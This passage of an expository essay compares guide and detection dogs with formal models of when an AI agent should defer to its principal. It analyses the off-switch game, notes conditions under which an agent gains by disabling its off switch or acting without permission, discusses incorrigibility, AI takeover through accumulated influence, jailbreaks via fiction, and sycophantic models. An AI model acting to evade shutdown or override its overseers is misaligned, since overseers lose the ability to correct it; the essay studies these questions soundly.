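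Other schools count differently. According to Guiding Eyes for the Blind's *Fact Sheet* (2023), more than half of the school's puppies become guide dogs or service dogs, or take another role in its programme. Vision Australia (2025) takes over 200 puppies into its programme each year, and 43 dogs graduated in 2025. These figures show that many dogs bred for guiding never do it, but not which school trains best. The Seeing Eye can afford to be selective because donors pay most of the $65,000 that each partnership costs.

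### Who takes the initiative

The handler gives the directions, but the handler and dog take turns leading. Researchers observed British and Hungarian blind people on half-hour walks with their guide dogs and counted how often each partner started an action. The dogs started some kinds of action more often, such as avoiding an obstacle or stepping up, and their owners started others more often. The initiative usually passed to the other partner after a short run of actions.

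The researchers then set up an obstacle course for guide dogs with their blind owners and pet dogs with their blindfolded owners. The groups differed in many ways, but in both, the initiative passed back and forth between dog and owner. The researchers suggest that people have bred dogs for this ability to take turns. The results for the pets show that it doesn't require guide dog training, but not that breeding is responsible, since a pet also has years of practice at doing things with its owner.

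In *Does dog-human attachment affect their inter-specific cooperation?*, Naderi, Miklósi and colleagues (2002) also used an obstacle course, to test whether dogs with a better bond to their owners cooperated better. Of the aspects of attachment they measured, only the dog's anxiety was related to how the pair behaved on the course. Fondness may keep a dog willing to work, as Humphrey thought, but it doesn't seem to be a good predictor of how well a pair works together.

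*Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017), which discusses guide dogs as a model for assistive machines, concludes that who is in charge must be able to change from moment to moment. That is true of individual steps, but the handler always chooses the destination. A dog that refuses to cross disobeys an order but still serves the handler's goal of reaching the other side alive. Unlike the dog at the vet's, the handler knows in advance why the guide dog will sometimes refuse, and has chosen a dog that will do so.

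### Leaving the route to the dog

A handler could give up more control and let the dog find the way. Gaunet and Besse (2019), in *Guide dogs' navigation after a single journey*, tested how well this works on streets a dog has walked only once. They took 23 experienced guide dogs to a residential area in France and taught them that "van" meant the researchers' van, where they would get a treat. An instructor walked each dog along a new route. Seven minutes later, the instructor put on a blindfold and told the dog to find the van, which was never visible from the starting point. There were four tasks, each on a different route.

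| Task | Length of first walk (metres) | Dogs that made no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the route | 298 | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Return the way they had come | 382 | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Take a shortcut | 258 | 18 of 23 (78%) |
| Find a way round a barrier | 172 | 16 of 23 (70%) |

Gaunet and Besse's main figures for the last two tasks are higher, at 80% and 87%, because they exclude mistakes dogs made before reaching the shortcut or the barrier. Three of the five dogs that failed the shortcut task had turned onto the longer route they already knew, which also led to the van, so a handler might not have minded. The dogs seem to have remembered the van's rough location better than the exact series of turns, but the routes were also shorter in the two tasks they did well on, so they may just have had less to remember.

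Most of the dogs would have taken a handler the wrong way on the first two tasks. When a dog took a wrong turn, the researchers stopped it and put it back on course, but a blind person out alone has nobody to do that. The test was harsh, since dogs and their owners usually need at least three or four trips to learn a route of 300 to 400 metres. On familiar streets, dogs can do much better. One owner told Craigon and colleagues, "If I say bank today, he'll take me straight there."

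Blokland, van Loef and colleagues (2025), in *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, interviewed ten instructors in the Netherlands who teach blind people to get around. The instructors said that a handler has to know a route by heart to give the right command at the right place. Some have the handler practise with a dog-sized cart, which the instructor steers, even if the handler already has a dog, because the dog might memorise a mistaken turn as part of the route. It is therefore safest for handlers to leave the route to the dog on streets they know well enough to notice when it goes wrong.

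### What goes wrong

In a companion study, Blokland and colleagues interviewed eleven people with visual impairments, six of whom had or used to have a guide dog. The drawback the interviewees mentioned most often was that dogs can get lost and lead their owners the wrong way. They also mentioned misunderstandings between dog and handler, and distractions such as food on the floor.

Distraction is very common. Nearly all of the 63 British owners in the study by Craigon and colleagues said their dog had some interest that could become a problem, such as food, scents or other dogs. Other people often cause the distraction. Some of the six Danish handlers in *Many Pros and a Little Cons* (Glintborg, Trettvik and colleagues, 2025) said strangers interrupted their dog three to ten times a day while it was working.

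The British owners praised their dogs most for keeping them safe in traffic. One owner twice told a dog to go forward on a main road, and the dog refused because a car was indicating. But some dogs behaved unpredictably near traffic, which their owners attributed to fear, distraction or being close to home. Owners found inconsistency harder to live with than a regular fault, because they could prepare for a dog that always pulled at the same corner.

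Some owners also complained of dogs that were too confident. One owner's dog decided for itself where they were going, and the owner said, "I'd rather he didn't." Owners valued a dog that refused a dangerous order, but not one that chose the route against their wishes. The handler can still decide what to do next after a dog refuses to cross, but a dog that turns down another street has already made that decision.

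These interviews probably understate the problems. Craigon and colleagues spoke only to people who had a working dog and had volunteered for research, so they missed partnerships that had already failed. Glintborg and colleagues cite a study of 118 guide dogs in New Zealand, in which 36% went back to the school before retirement age. Some went back because they guided poorly, and others because the dog or the handler had become ill or the handler's way of life had changed.

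A handler gives up some control and information even when the dog does nothing wrong. The Dutch instructors explained that a white cane detects obstacles, while a dog avoids them. A cane user who taps a familiar bollard knows where they are, but a person with a dog may walk past it without noticing. One trainer interviewed by Hwang and colleagues said a handler could have a dog for ten years before learning that a particular obstacle was there. As the dog works more smoothly, the handler learns less about the street and has more trouble noticing a wrong turn.

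Handlers find other ways to check where they are. One Dutch handler knows when they are halfway along a forest path because the dog always stops there for a drink. Some use a cane to confirm that they have reached a staircase or a reception desk. A Danish handler felt able to go to Paris alone with a dog and a GPS device, which gives their position without relying on the dog.

### Justified and mistaken refusals

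When a guide dog refuses to move, the handler has to work out whether it has seen a danger or been distracted, for example by food. The handler can feel some clues through the harness. Owners told Craigon and colleagues that distraction often began with a pull, and one described a dog that wagged its tail and sped up when it noticed another dog. A dog that is refusing an order to cross stands still, but a frightened or confused dog may do the same, so the handler needs other evidence.

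A handler can often check a hazard by touch if it stays in place. *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (Israel Guide Dog Center, 2025) describes a dog that stops at the door of a bus because there is a wide gap between the bus and the kerb. The handler can find the gap with a foot or a cane. A car is harder to check because it may be gone a few seconds later. The handler might hear it pass, or a passer-by might mention it. Otherwise, the handler can't tell whether the dog was wrong or saw a quiet car or a bicycle.

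| | The dog refuses to cross | The dog crosses |
|---|---|---|
| There is a danger | The handler may hear it pass, or may never learn what it was | The handler may notice a near miss, or the car may hit them |
| There is no danger | The handler waits for nothing and often can't tell | They reach the other side |

When a guide dog refuses to cross, waiting delays the handler by a few seconds, while overriding a justified refusal could kill them. Mathematical models of refusal make this trade-off exact, but waiting is sensible even without one. However, handlers seldom discover mistaken refusals, because they don't step into the road to check whether the dog was right. A handler who praises every refusal may also be teaching the dog to stop for no reason.

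The owner whose dog refused to move for the indicating car believed the dog had saved them from being knocked down. That may well be true, but the owner could not know what would have happened if the dog had obeyed, because the driver might have seen them and waited.

Handlers have to judge a single refusal partly by the dog's record, which takes time to build. One of the Danish handlers said that learning to work together takes six months to a year. Another recalled losing all sense of direction in the early months while the dog "just stood there calmly". The dog may have been waiting for a command, since it was the handler's job to know the way. A new handler can easily confuse such waiting with a refusal.

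Experience helps less with the most dangerous mistake, which is obeying an order the dog should have refused. If a car swerves silently round the pair, the handler will count the crossing as a success. Training can expose some of these failures because a sighted person is watching, but only dangerous orders test whether the dog will refuse them. Suppose a dog refuses all thirty dangerous orders it receives in training. If each order is an independent test, a dog that wrongly obeys one in ten would have only a 4% chance of refusing all thirty, but a dog that wrongly obeys one in twenty would have a 21% chance. Thirty refusals are therefore weak evidence against a failure rate of one in twenty.

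After training, the handler crosses many more roads, usually with nobody there to count the near misses. A sighted friend who occasionally walked a few steps behind, as the training manager does, would see some of them.

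## When a better-informed agent has reason to obey

A guide dog sees dangers that its handler can't, but the handler knows where they are going and why. An agent that wants to serve its principal needs a way to decide when to let the principal overrule its judgement. Several mathematical models address this, and their results depend heavily on the assumptions made about the two parties.

### The off-switch game

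The best-known model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). An agent wants whatever is best for its principal but isn't certain what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch so that nobody can stop it. It can also switch itself off, or tell the principal what it would like to do and wait for the principal to let it go ahead or switch it off.

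If the principal always decides correctly, the agent never loses by waiting for the principal's decision, because only bad actions get stopped. This is true even if the agent is 99% sure that an action is good, since the principal would stop it only in the 1% of cases where it is bad.

Real principals make mistakes, and a simplified version of the game shows how much these matter. Suppose the action is worth +G to the principal with probability p and −G otherwise, while switching off is worth nothing. On average, acting at once is worth

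pG − (1 − p)G = G(2p − 1).

Now suppose the agent waits, and the principal decides wrongly with probability e, by stopping a good action or approving a bad one. Waiting is worth

p(1 − e)G − (1 − p)eG = G(p − e).

Waiting is better when p − e > 2p − 1, that is, when e < 1 − p. An agent that acts at once is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it should wait only if the principal is wrong less often than that. The values below are for a principal who is wrong 10% of the time.

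| Probability that the action is good (p) | Acting at once | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40G | 0.60G |
| 0.90 | 0.80G | 0.80G |
| 0.95 | 0.90G | 0.85G |
| 0.99 | 0.98G | 0.89G |

This is discouraging for people who hope to keep final control over much more capable agents. If the agent's judgement keeps improving and theirs does not, the agent will eventually serve them better by ignoring the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

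The simplified calculation assumes that the agent and principal share the same goals. The principal's good judgement would give an agent with other goals no reason to wait, since the principal would use that judgement to stop the agent.

It also assumes that a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good. If a good action has benefit G and a bad one does harm L, waiting is better when (1 − p)(1 − e)L is greater than peG. The agent in the table that is 95% sure, with a principal who is wrong twice as often as it is, should still wait if the possible harm is more than about 2.1 times the possible benefit. An agent can therefore have good reason to check a dangerous action with a principal whose judgement is worse than its own.

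Unequal stakes can also make waiting less worthwhile. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses an AI assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5. Asking adds little because the hotel is probably good, and if it is bad, the average loss is only 5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice's answer. With these numbers, Rob would do better to book without asking if it misheard more than about 1.2% of the time.

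Finally, the calculation assumes that the principal's mistakes are independent of the agent's, so the principal is wrong 10% of the time whether the agent is nearly certain or has serious doubts. If both find the same cases hard, the principal will be wrong more often when the agent most needs help. For an agent that is 70% sure, waiting stops being worthwhile once the principal is wrong in more than 30% of such cases.

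Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for an agent whose beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ²S − |μ|C.

C is the probability that the principal overrides the agent's best guess. S measures how much the principal's probability of approving the action rises with the action's value. The first term is what the principal's judgement adds, and it is larger when the agent is less certain. The second term, |μ|C, is what the agent would expect to lose if the overrides were random and unrelated to the action's value.

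Designers might therefore try to make an agent less certain of what people want, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an agent with too much uncertainty would ask too often to be much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of value is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from, as a more capable agent usually would.

Even an uncertain agent might not want the principal's answer. Neth argues that an agent designed to give special weight to the worst case could refuse free information because it might be misleading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other ways to learn what the principal wants might disable its off switch, use those instead and decide by itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent's deference depends on its other sources of information and on how accurately it judges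 its own reliability.

### When the agent misunderstands its principal

In the simplified game, p is the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose an agent believes it is right 95% of the time but is actually right only 70% of the time. If its principal is wrong 10% of the time, the agent will act at once and gain 0.4G on average, when it could have gained 0.6G by waiting.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this problem as a person giving a series of orders to an agent, which can follow or ignore each one. The person chooses between options by weighing their features, such as the length and safety of a route. The agent knows the features but has to learn from the orders how much each one matters to the person. A blindly obedient agent repeats all of the person's mistakes, but an agent that has learned these weights can recognise an order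 that doesn't fit them and do what the person would have preferred.

Milli and colleagues proved that the best agent of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the person makes mistakes. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best choice.

The proof assumes that the agent knows every feature the person cares about. In simulations, an agent missing some of these features could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The agent became more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

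A guide robot might know, for example, that its handler cares about short routes and safe crossings, but not that the handler likes to walk past a friend's café. If the handler orders a longer route with more crossings, the robot will treat the order as a mistake and go the short way. The robot would then be like the guide dog whose owner complained that the dog decided where they were going.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for an agent to check whether it has left out a feature that the person cares about. The agent obeys the first ten orders, even when it would choose differently. For each order, it works out which weights on the features it knows would best explain that order alone, and whether those weights would have led it to the same choice. They nearly always would if it knows the right features. If they often would not, the agent is probably missing a feature and should keep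 obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the agents' results when features were missing and made no difference when none were.

An agent therefore has good reason to override its principal when the principal often makes mistakes, the agent has seen enough orders to learn from, and its model includes everything that matters to the principal. If its model leaves something out, obeying may be better even when the principal is quite unreliable. But the agent can feel equally sure in both cases, just as the people who rated Oliver's mood from the scene around him thought they were watching the dog.

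Programming errors in an agent's model of human values can also remove its reason to follow a shutdown command, as Carey (2017) describes in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. These errors are worrying because people are especially likely to need the off switch when they have programmed the agent badly. Carey recommends looking for systems whose obedience depends on less of the program being correct, such as one small module that engineers have verified. Milli and colleagues would like agents eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but think it is crucial for now that agents err on the side of obedience.

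### When each party knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, only the principal knows what the action is worth, whereas a guide dog and its handler each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to such cases, assuming a principal who reasons perfectly. It proves that the agent can always wait for the principal's decision without losing anything if the principal knows everything the agent knows, and that the agent never needs to wait if it knows everything the principal knows.

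Their main example falls between the two. An AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files that works on only one version of the user's operating system, either the old or the new. The assistant knows which version the code is for, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following value in each.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
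|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks permission but can't tell the user which code it has. A user with the old version should refuse, since running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a user with the new version should agree. This policy is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The assistant can do better by asking only about code for the new version, which could crash the computer. It runs code for the old version without asking, because the worst result is −1. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An agent with the same goals as its principal therefore does best in this example by sometimes acting without asking, even though the principal reasons perfectly.

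If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent that can report everything it has observed can leave every decision to the principal. A guide dog can't report everything it has observed, so its handler feels it stop without knowing why.

Partial improvements in communication don't always help the principal keep control. Garber and colleagues found that letting the agent send more messages sometimes made it ask permission less often. In another case, the agent asked less often when the user knew more precisely which version the computer ran. The user's results were never worse in these cases, but the agent acted without permission more often. A principal who wants a veto for safety may accept slightly worse results to keep it.

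### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, based a model directly on guide dogs. At each step the handler, called the leader, proposes an action, and the dog, called the follower, obeys or refuses. If the dog refuses, nothing changes and the leader proposes again. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

Each action reaches the goal, harms the leader or does neither, and the follower can always tell which. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal but can't tell which of the others are harmful. These are the payoffs for each step.

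| Proposed action | If the follower obeys | If the follower refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Leader 1, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |
| Harms the leader | Leader −1, follower −1 | Leader 0, follower 1 |
| Does neither | Leader 0, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |

In a one-step game, these payoffs produce the behaviour people want from a guide dog. The follower refuses harmful orders and obeys the rest, and the leader proposes the goal if it is available.

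In a longer game, the pair can enter what Hornig and Mirsky call a *safety trap*, a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. The follower can keep refusing harmful orders forever and earn a point each time, while the leader stays safe but never reaches the goal.

The follower may even gain by refusing a good order. Suppose it loses 1 point by refusing to take the leader to the goal. If the leader then orders something harmful, refusing brings the follower back to 0, the same as if it had obeyed at the start. Refusing a second harmful order brings it to 1, so stalling leaves it better off from the second such refusal on.

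Hornig and Mirsky say the leader should keep proposing the goal. A refusal leaves the pair where they were, so the same action is still available. If the follower keeps refusing, its score falls to −1, −2, −3 and so on, and it never gets a harmful order to refuse, so it does best to obey the first time.

This works when the goal is one step away. Hornig and Mirsky seem to overstate the result when they conclude, by reasoning backwards from the last step, that the pair will always reach the goal if there is a safe way to it. Suppose two harmless paths lie ahead, one towards the goal and the other into a safety trap. Under the rules, the leader can recognise only an action that reaches the goal immediately, so it may propose the wrong path. The follower would lose a point by refusing a harmless step and can expect to earn points in the trap, so it obeys.

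Repeating an order is also safer in the game than at a real kerb. The leader in the game knows that an action that reaches the goal can't be harmful, but a handler who says "forward" towards the right building may send both handler and dog in front of a car. If the dog sometimes gives in to repeated orders, the handler could override a justified refusal. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that their game leaves out moving hazards, and that real AI systems make mistakes.

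The payoffs partly cause the safety trap. Hornig and Mirsky see an advantage in not having to reward the follower for reaching the goal, because the follower then needs to know only about safety. But the follower earns a reward for each dangerous order it refuses, so it gains when the leader keeps giving them. A designer could give it nothing for a correct refusal, keep the penalties for mistakes and add a small reward for reaching the goal. The follower would still refuse harmful orders but would have no reason to prefer the trap.

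### From an order to a refusal

In these games, the agent already knows which actions it is choosing between and what each order means, but a real agent has to work this out. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) sets out five steps that Mirsky and Peter Stone first proposed for a guide robot.

1. *Global objectives.* The agent has standing goals that apply whatever the order, such as keeping the handler safe.
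2. *Local objectives.* It interprets what the handler wants at the moment, such as turning left at the corner.
3. *Plan recognition.* It infers how the handler intends to achieve this, including what is likely to come after the turn.
4. *Consistency check.* It checks whether the plan conflicts with its standing goals or with what the handler wants.
5. *Mediation.* If there is a conflict, it suggests another plan, asks for clarification or, if necessary, refuses.

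In Mirsky's example, the handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but later leads to a crossing the handler can't safely manage. The robot suggests a different route straight away. A guide dog that has learned to refuse dangerous orders needs much less foresight, because the danger is right in front of it. It also has fewer ways to respond, and usually stands still.

An agent that infers its handler's plan can prevent problems earlier, but it also has more chances to misunderstand the handler, who may intend to stop at a shop before the crossing. Asking is therefore better than refusing if there is time, but there is no time to ask when a car is coming.

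Mirsky would at first limit such agents to settings where they share all their objectives with the people they work with, where there are clear limits on what they may do, and where human designers have ultimate control. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit an agent's ability to disobey. Users already get language models to ignore safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction, and an agent that can override instructions might be persuaded to override its own safeguards.

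*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a machine should be able to refuse only if it can justify the refusal, and that people should have the last word in at least some situations. Reasons would make a refusal easier to check. If a guide robot says that a bicycle is coming from the left, the handler can listen for it or ask a passer-by, and can keep a better record of the robot's mistakes. But reasons are less useful to a principal who can't follow or check them, and an agent could make a mistaken refusal sound convincing if it is much better at arguing than its principal.

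### Does economics cover less rational principals?

In most of the models so far, the agent wants what is good for the principal. Economists who use principal-agent theory usually assume that the agent also has interests of its own. If the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can earn more than the least it would accept for the job. Economists call the extra an *agency rent*. A builder might earn one by charging for three days' work on a job that only builders know takes two.

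Researchers now apply this theory to AI. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) uses it and the law of agency to analyse AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. However, it is disputed whether the theory explains much about principals who are less rational than their agents.

The economist Robin Hanson used the theory in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* to criticise a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In the scenario, AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints. These targets gradually diverge from what people want, and people lose control of where society is going. Hanson took this to mean that as AI agents became more capable, their agency rents would grow so much that people would end up worse off than before.

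Hanson replied that economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination between agents, but have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models typically assume a perfectly rational agent, yet the rents the agent earns are still modest. Hanson also imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable ones.

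But most of these models assume that the principal is perfectly rational too. For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the literature and consulted several contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. If economists have hardly studied such cases, it means little that they have not found smarter agents to be a problem.

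Carlier and Davidson's more serious objection is that the principal in most models knows every action the agent could take, and is unsure only which one it will choose. They cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask an AI system to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It finds a chemical reaction that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Anyone who had thought of this reaction would have forbidden it. A model that assumes the principal knows every possible action can't show how dangerous it is to overlook one.

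Hanson replied to critics that some models combine a less rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these models don't show hugely greater rents. Christiano thought economists would treat a difference in reasoning ability much like a difference in information. An adviser who can work out what the young monarch can't has an advantage similar to having a secret, and having a secret increases an adviser's rents.

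Christiano also denied that the scenario needs unusually large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents, grow rich and influential, and leave people with a shrinking share of control over the future. People might be richer than before, unless there was a conflict. Agency rents measure only what the agent gains from the job, not what it later does with the money.

The models also usually assume that courts enforce contracts, a protection monarchs have not always had. Edward V of England came to the throne at twelve in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector had replaced him as Richard III. One such case doesn't refute Hanson, since adult monarchs have also lost their thrones to their advisers. Testing the claim would require comparing how often this happened to children and to adults, and with more and less capable advisers. But Edward's case, like that of Cotra's eight-year-old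 heir, does show that a capable adviser is a benefit only if the person advised can choose a loyal one or somebody else can restrain a disloyal one.

The more recent *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) addresses part of the gap by modeling an agent that knows of possible actions the principal has never thought of. Under some conditions, the agent gains most by keeping the principal unaware of useful options, because the principal will then accept higher rents. But if the agent can make a new proposal later, the principal accepts many of its proposals, and Auster and Pavoni find that both benefit. The critics are right that an agent can profit from what its principal has failed to think of, and Hanson is right that the principal can still benefit. That holds for an agent that, unlike Richard III, needs the principal's consent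 to change the deal.

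## Detection dogs and handlers who cannot smell the target

A detection dog usually works for a toy or some food, which it gets by reporting an odour that its handler cannot smell. Its interest is simpler than that of the agents in economic models, who exploit what their principals don't know. Police forces and armies use detection dogs to look for drugs, explosives and human remains, and others use them to look for bed bugs, wildlife and disease. The handler, who is the principal, chooses where to search, watches the dog and tells others what it has found.

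### From an odour to an alert

Trainers begin by rewarding the dog for finding the target odour. In *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings*, Mallikarjun, Swartz and colleagues (2023) taught three pet dogs to find droppings from deer with this fatal brain disease. Each dog started with two jars, one of which held droppings from an infected deer. Whenever the dog sniffed that jar, a trainer sounded a clicker and gave a reward, whatever the dog did next. Later the dog had to change its behaviour in some way at the right jar, and eventually to give a full *alert*, the trained response by which a detection dog reports its target. Two of the dogs alerted by standing and staring for two seconds and the third by sitting, while other detection dogs lie down or bark. The trainers kept moving the samples, added gloves and paper towels as distractions, and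 ran some trials with no infected sample so that the dogs also learned to leave without alerting.

Errors can enter at five points.

1. The dog may have learned a different odour from the one its trainers intended.
2. The handler may never bring the dog close enough to the target to smell it.
3. The dog may smell the target and not alert.
4. The dog may alert where there is no target.
5. The handler may overlook an alert, or report one that the dog did not give.

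Trainers can teach the wrong odour without noticing. *Working Dogs*, an editorial on research in this field, describes a group whose disease-detecting dogs suddenly got much worse at their task. The researchers found that people had put a dipstick in some urine samples but not others, and that this difference had helped the dogs during early training. Dogs can also learn a target too narrowly. In an experiment described in *Canine Olfaction*, a review, 87% of dogs that had learned to find potassium chlorate failed to report at least one of four explosive mixtures containing it.

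When a dog misses a target, it has often noticed something. Concha, Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Using Sniffing Behavior to Differentiate True Negative from False Negative Responses*, filmed ten dogs checking a carousel with eight containers and analyzed the film frame by frame. On average, the dogs sniffed for 0.27 seconds at containers they rightly ignored, 0.41 seconds at targets they missed and 0.50 seconds at targets they reported. They often sniffed a missed target a second time, but never a container they rightly ignored. A handler could hardly see the 0.14-second difference between missed targets and rightly ignored containers. Sniffing time would not expose false alerts either, because the dogs sniffed for about as long before those as before correct ones.

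Handlers do add some information of their own. In a field test, the dogs trained on deer droppings alerted at 8 infected samples and 14 healthy ones, and their handlers judged whether each alert was correct. The handlers accepted all 8 correct alerts and 8 of the 14 false ones. Half of the alerts they accepted were wrong, compared with 64% of all the dogs' alerts. These handlers had little experience of searching outdoors, and more experienced ones might do better.

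The handler also affects how well the dog works. Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018), in *You Are Not My Handler!*, tested nine dogs with two handlers. The dogs detected fewer targets with the second handler, and three did not work for that handler at all. A test result therefore describes how a particular dog works with a particular handler.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to be able to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually got the answer wrong when the questioner did not know it, or when blinkers kept Hans from seeing the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping, and straightened up slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him.

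The horse Clever Hans repeated his questioners' own answers to them, and they took this as evidence of what he knew. Harder sums would not have exposed the mistake as long as the questioner could do them. Any agent that reads its principal well can mislead in this way, as some AI models do when they tell users what the users already believe.

A handler on a real search does not know whether or where a target is hidden, but may have a strong opinion. A police officer who has stopped a nervous driver, for example, may expect to find drugs in the car. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011), a legal analysis of detection dog evidence, includes one co-author's list of ways handlers cued dogs during training and tests for homeland security work. The handlers changed their tone of voice, tapped a surface repeatedly, stared at a likely hiding place, tightened the lead, circled back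 to a spot the dog had already sniffed or simply stood still. A handler who suspects that something is hidden in the boot of a car could do several of these things without meaning to.

### Red paper in a church

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested whether a handler's belief can affect the outcome of a search. They recruited 18 law enforcement teams, all certified to detect drugs, explosives or both. Each team searched each of four rooms in a church twice. According to UC Davis (2011), the researchers chose the church because it was unlikely ever to have contained drugs or explosives.

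The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three targets, and that red paper would mark a target in two of the rooms. None of the rooms contained a target. One room had only red paper, another had only hidden sausages and tennis balls to attract the dogs, a third had red paper where the sausages and balls were hidden, and the last had neither.

Every alert was therefore false, and the handlers reported 225 in 144 searches. They reported at least one in 85% of the searches, and apparently only one team reported none. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. They also reported more alerts at the paper than at the unmarked sausages and tennis balls, so the suggestion made to the handlers influenced the alerts more than the food and toys that might have interested the dogs did.

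The average number of alerts did not differ reliably between the rooms. The handlers had reason to expect targets in all four rooms, and there was no comparison group that believed a room was empty, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 225 alerts these teams would have reported without that expectation. The clustering of alerts at the red paper is good evidence that a handler's belief affects where alerts occur. The evidence that belief makes alerts more common is weaker, although searches without any alert were more frequent in the rooms without paper.

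The experiment also cannot show how the handlers' belief affected the results. A handler who expects a target at the red paper may slow down there, and the dog may take this as a cue to sit. Or the dog may sniff the paper with interest, and the handler may call that an alert. Lit and colleagues point out that Hans's audience also read what they expected into what he did. The observers in the church wrote down what the handlers reported and nobody filmed the searches, so the results fit both explanations. A handler who cues the dog needs to move differently or stay out of its sight, while a handler who misreads the dog needs one with a clearer alert, or a second person to judge whether it has alerted.

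Separate evidence indicates that cueing happens. Ensminger and Papet describe an experiment in which dogs smelled fragments of a car bomb and then followed a trail to the person who had handled it. Two dogs picked out the wrong person, and the researchers concluded from the video that the handlers had cued the dogs, even though the handlers knew the cameras were running.

Ensminger and Papet also object that the church may not have been free of target odours. At the start of each day, an experimenter carried bagged marijuana and gunpowder into every room to keep up the pretence of hiding them. Some dogs may have alerted to odour left in the air, but this does not explain why the alerts clustered at the red paper.

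### What changes when handlers know the number of targets

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, gave handlers true rather than false information. They tested 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, whose dogs search for essential oils in competitions. Each team searched three areas. The first two each contained one target, and the third contained none. The researchers told about half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty. The others knew only that they would search three areas.

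This knowledge changed how the sport teams searched. Sport teams without it spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. The professional teams showed no reliable difference. But the informed handlers did not report fewer false alerts in either group. Overall, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams reported an alert in the empty area. Eight of the informed sport handlers had already found both targets and could have worked out that the last area was empty, but two of them still reported an alert there.

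The result seems to conflict with the church experiment, but the information may hardly have changed what the handlers believed. In a survey afterwards, informed and uninformed handlers gave similar answers about whether they had expected a target in the last area. Many teams had also missed a target earlier, so an informed handler who had found only one of the two could reasonably think that the other was still to come. The two experiments also gave handlers different kinds of belief, because red paper marked the exact place to slow down or look closely, while a handler who believed there was a target somewhere in the room had no particular place to focus on.

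The sport dogs' false alerts came about 20 seconds later in a search than their correct ones. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a dog that has found nothing for a while may try an alert in the hope of a reward. If so, dogs give some false alerts for their own benefit and would give them even if the handler had no expectations.

### Checking a nose that nobody can match

People can't check a detection dog's work by smell, so examiners hide the samples themselves and know where the dog should alert. A dog that alerted to everything would get a perfect score if every container held a target, so a good test also includes containers without one, some with distractions such as food or packaging, and entire searches with no target.

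The most common procedure is a *single-blind test*, in which the handler does not know where the samples are but an evaluator does. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020) reports that working teams often prefer it because the handler can find out at once whether to reward the dog. But the evaluator may give the answer away to the dog or the handler, as Hans's questioners did to him. NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment* defines a *double-blind test* as one in which neither the handler, the evaluator nor anyone else in the test area knows whether there is a target or where it is. The same is true in a real search.

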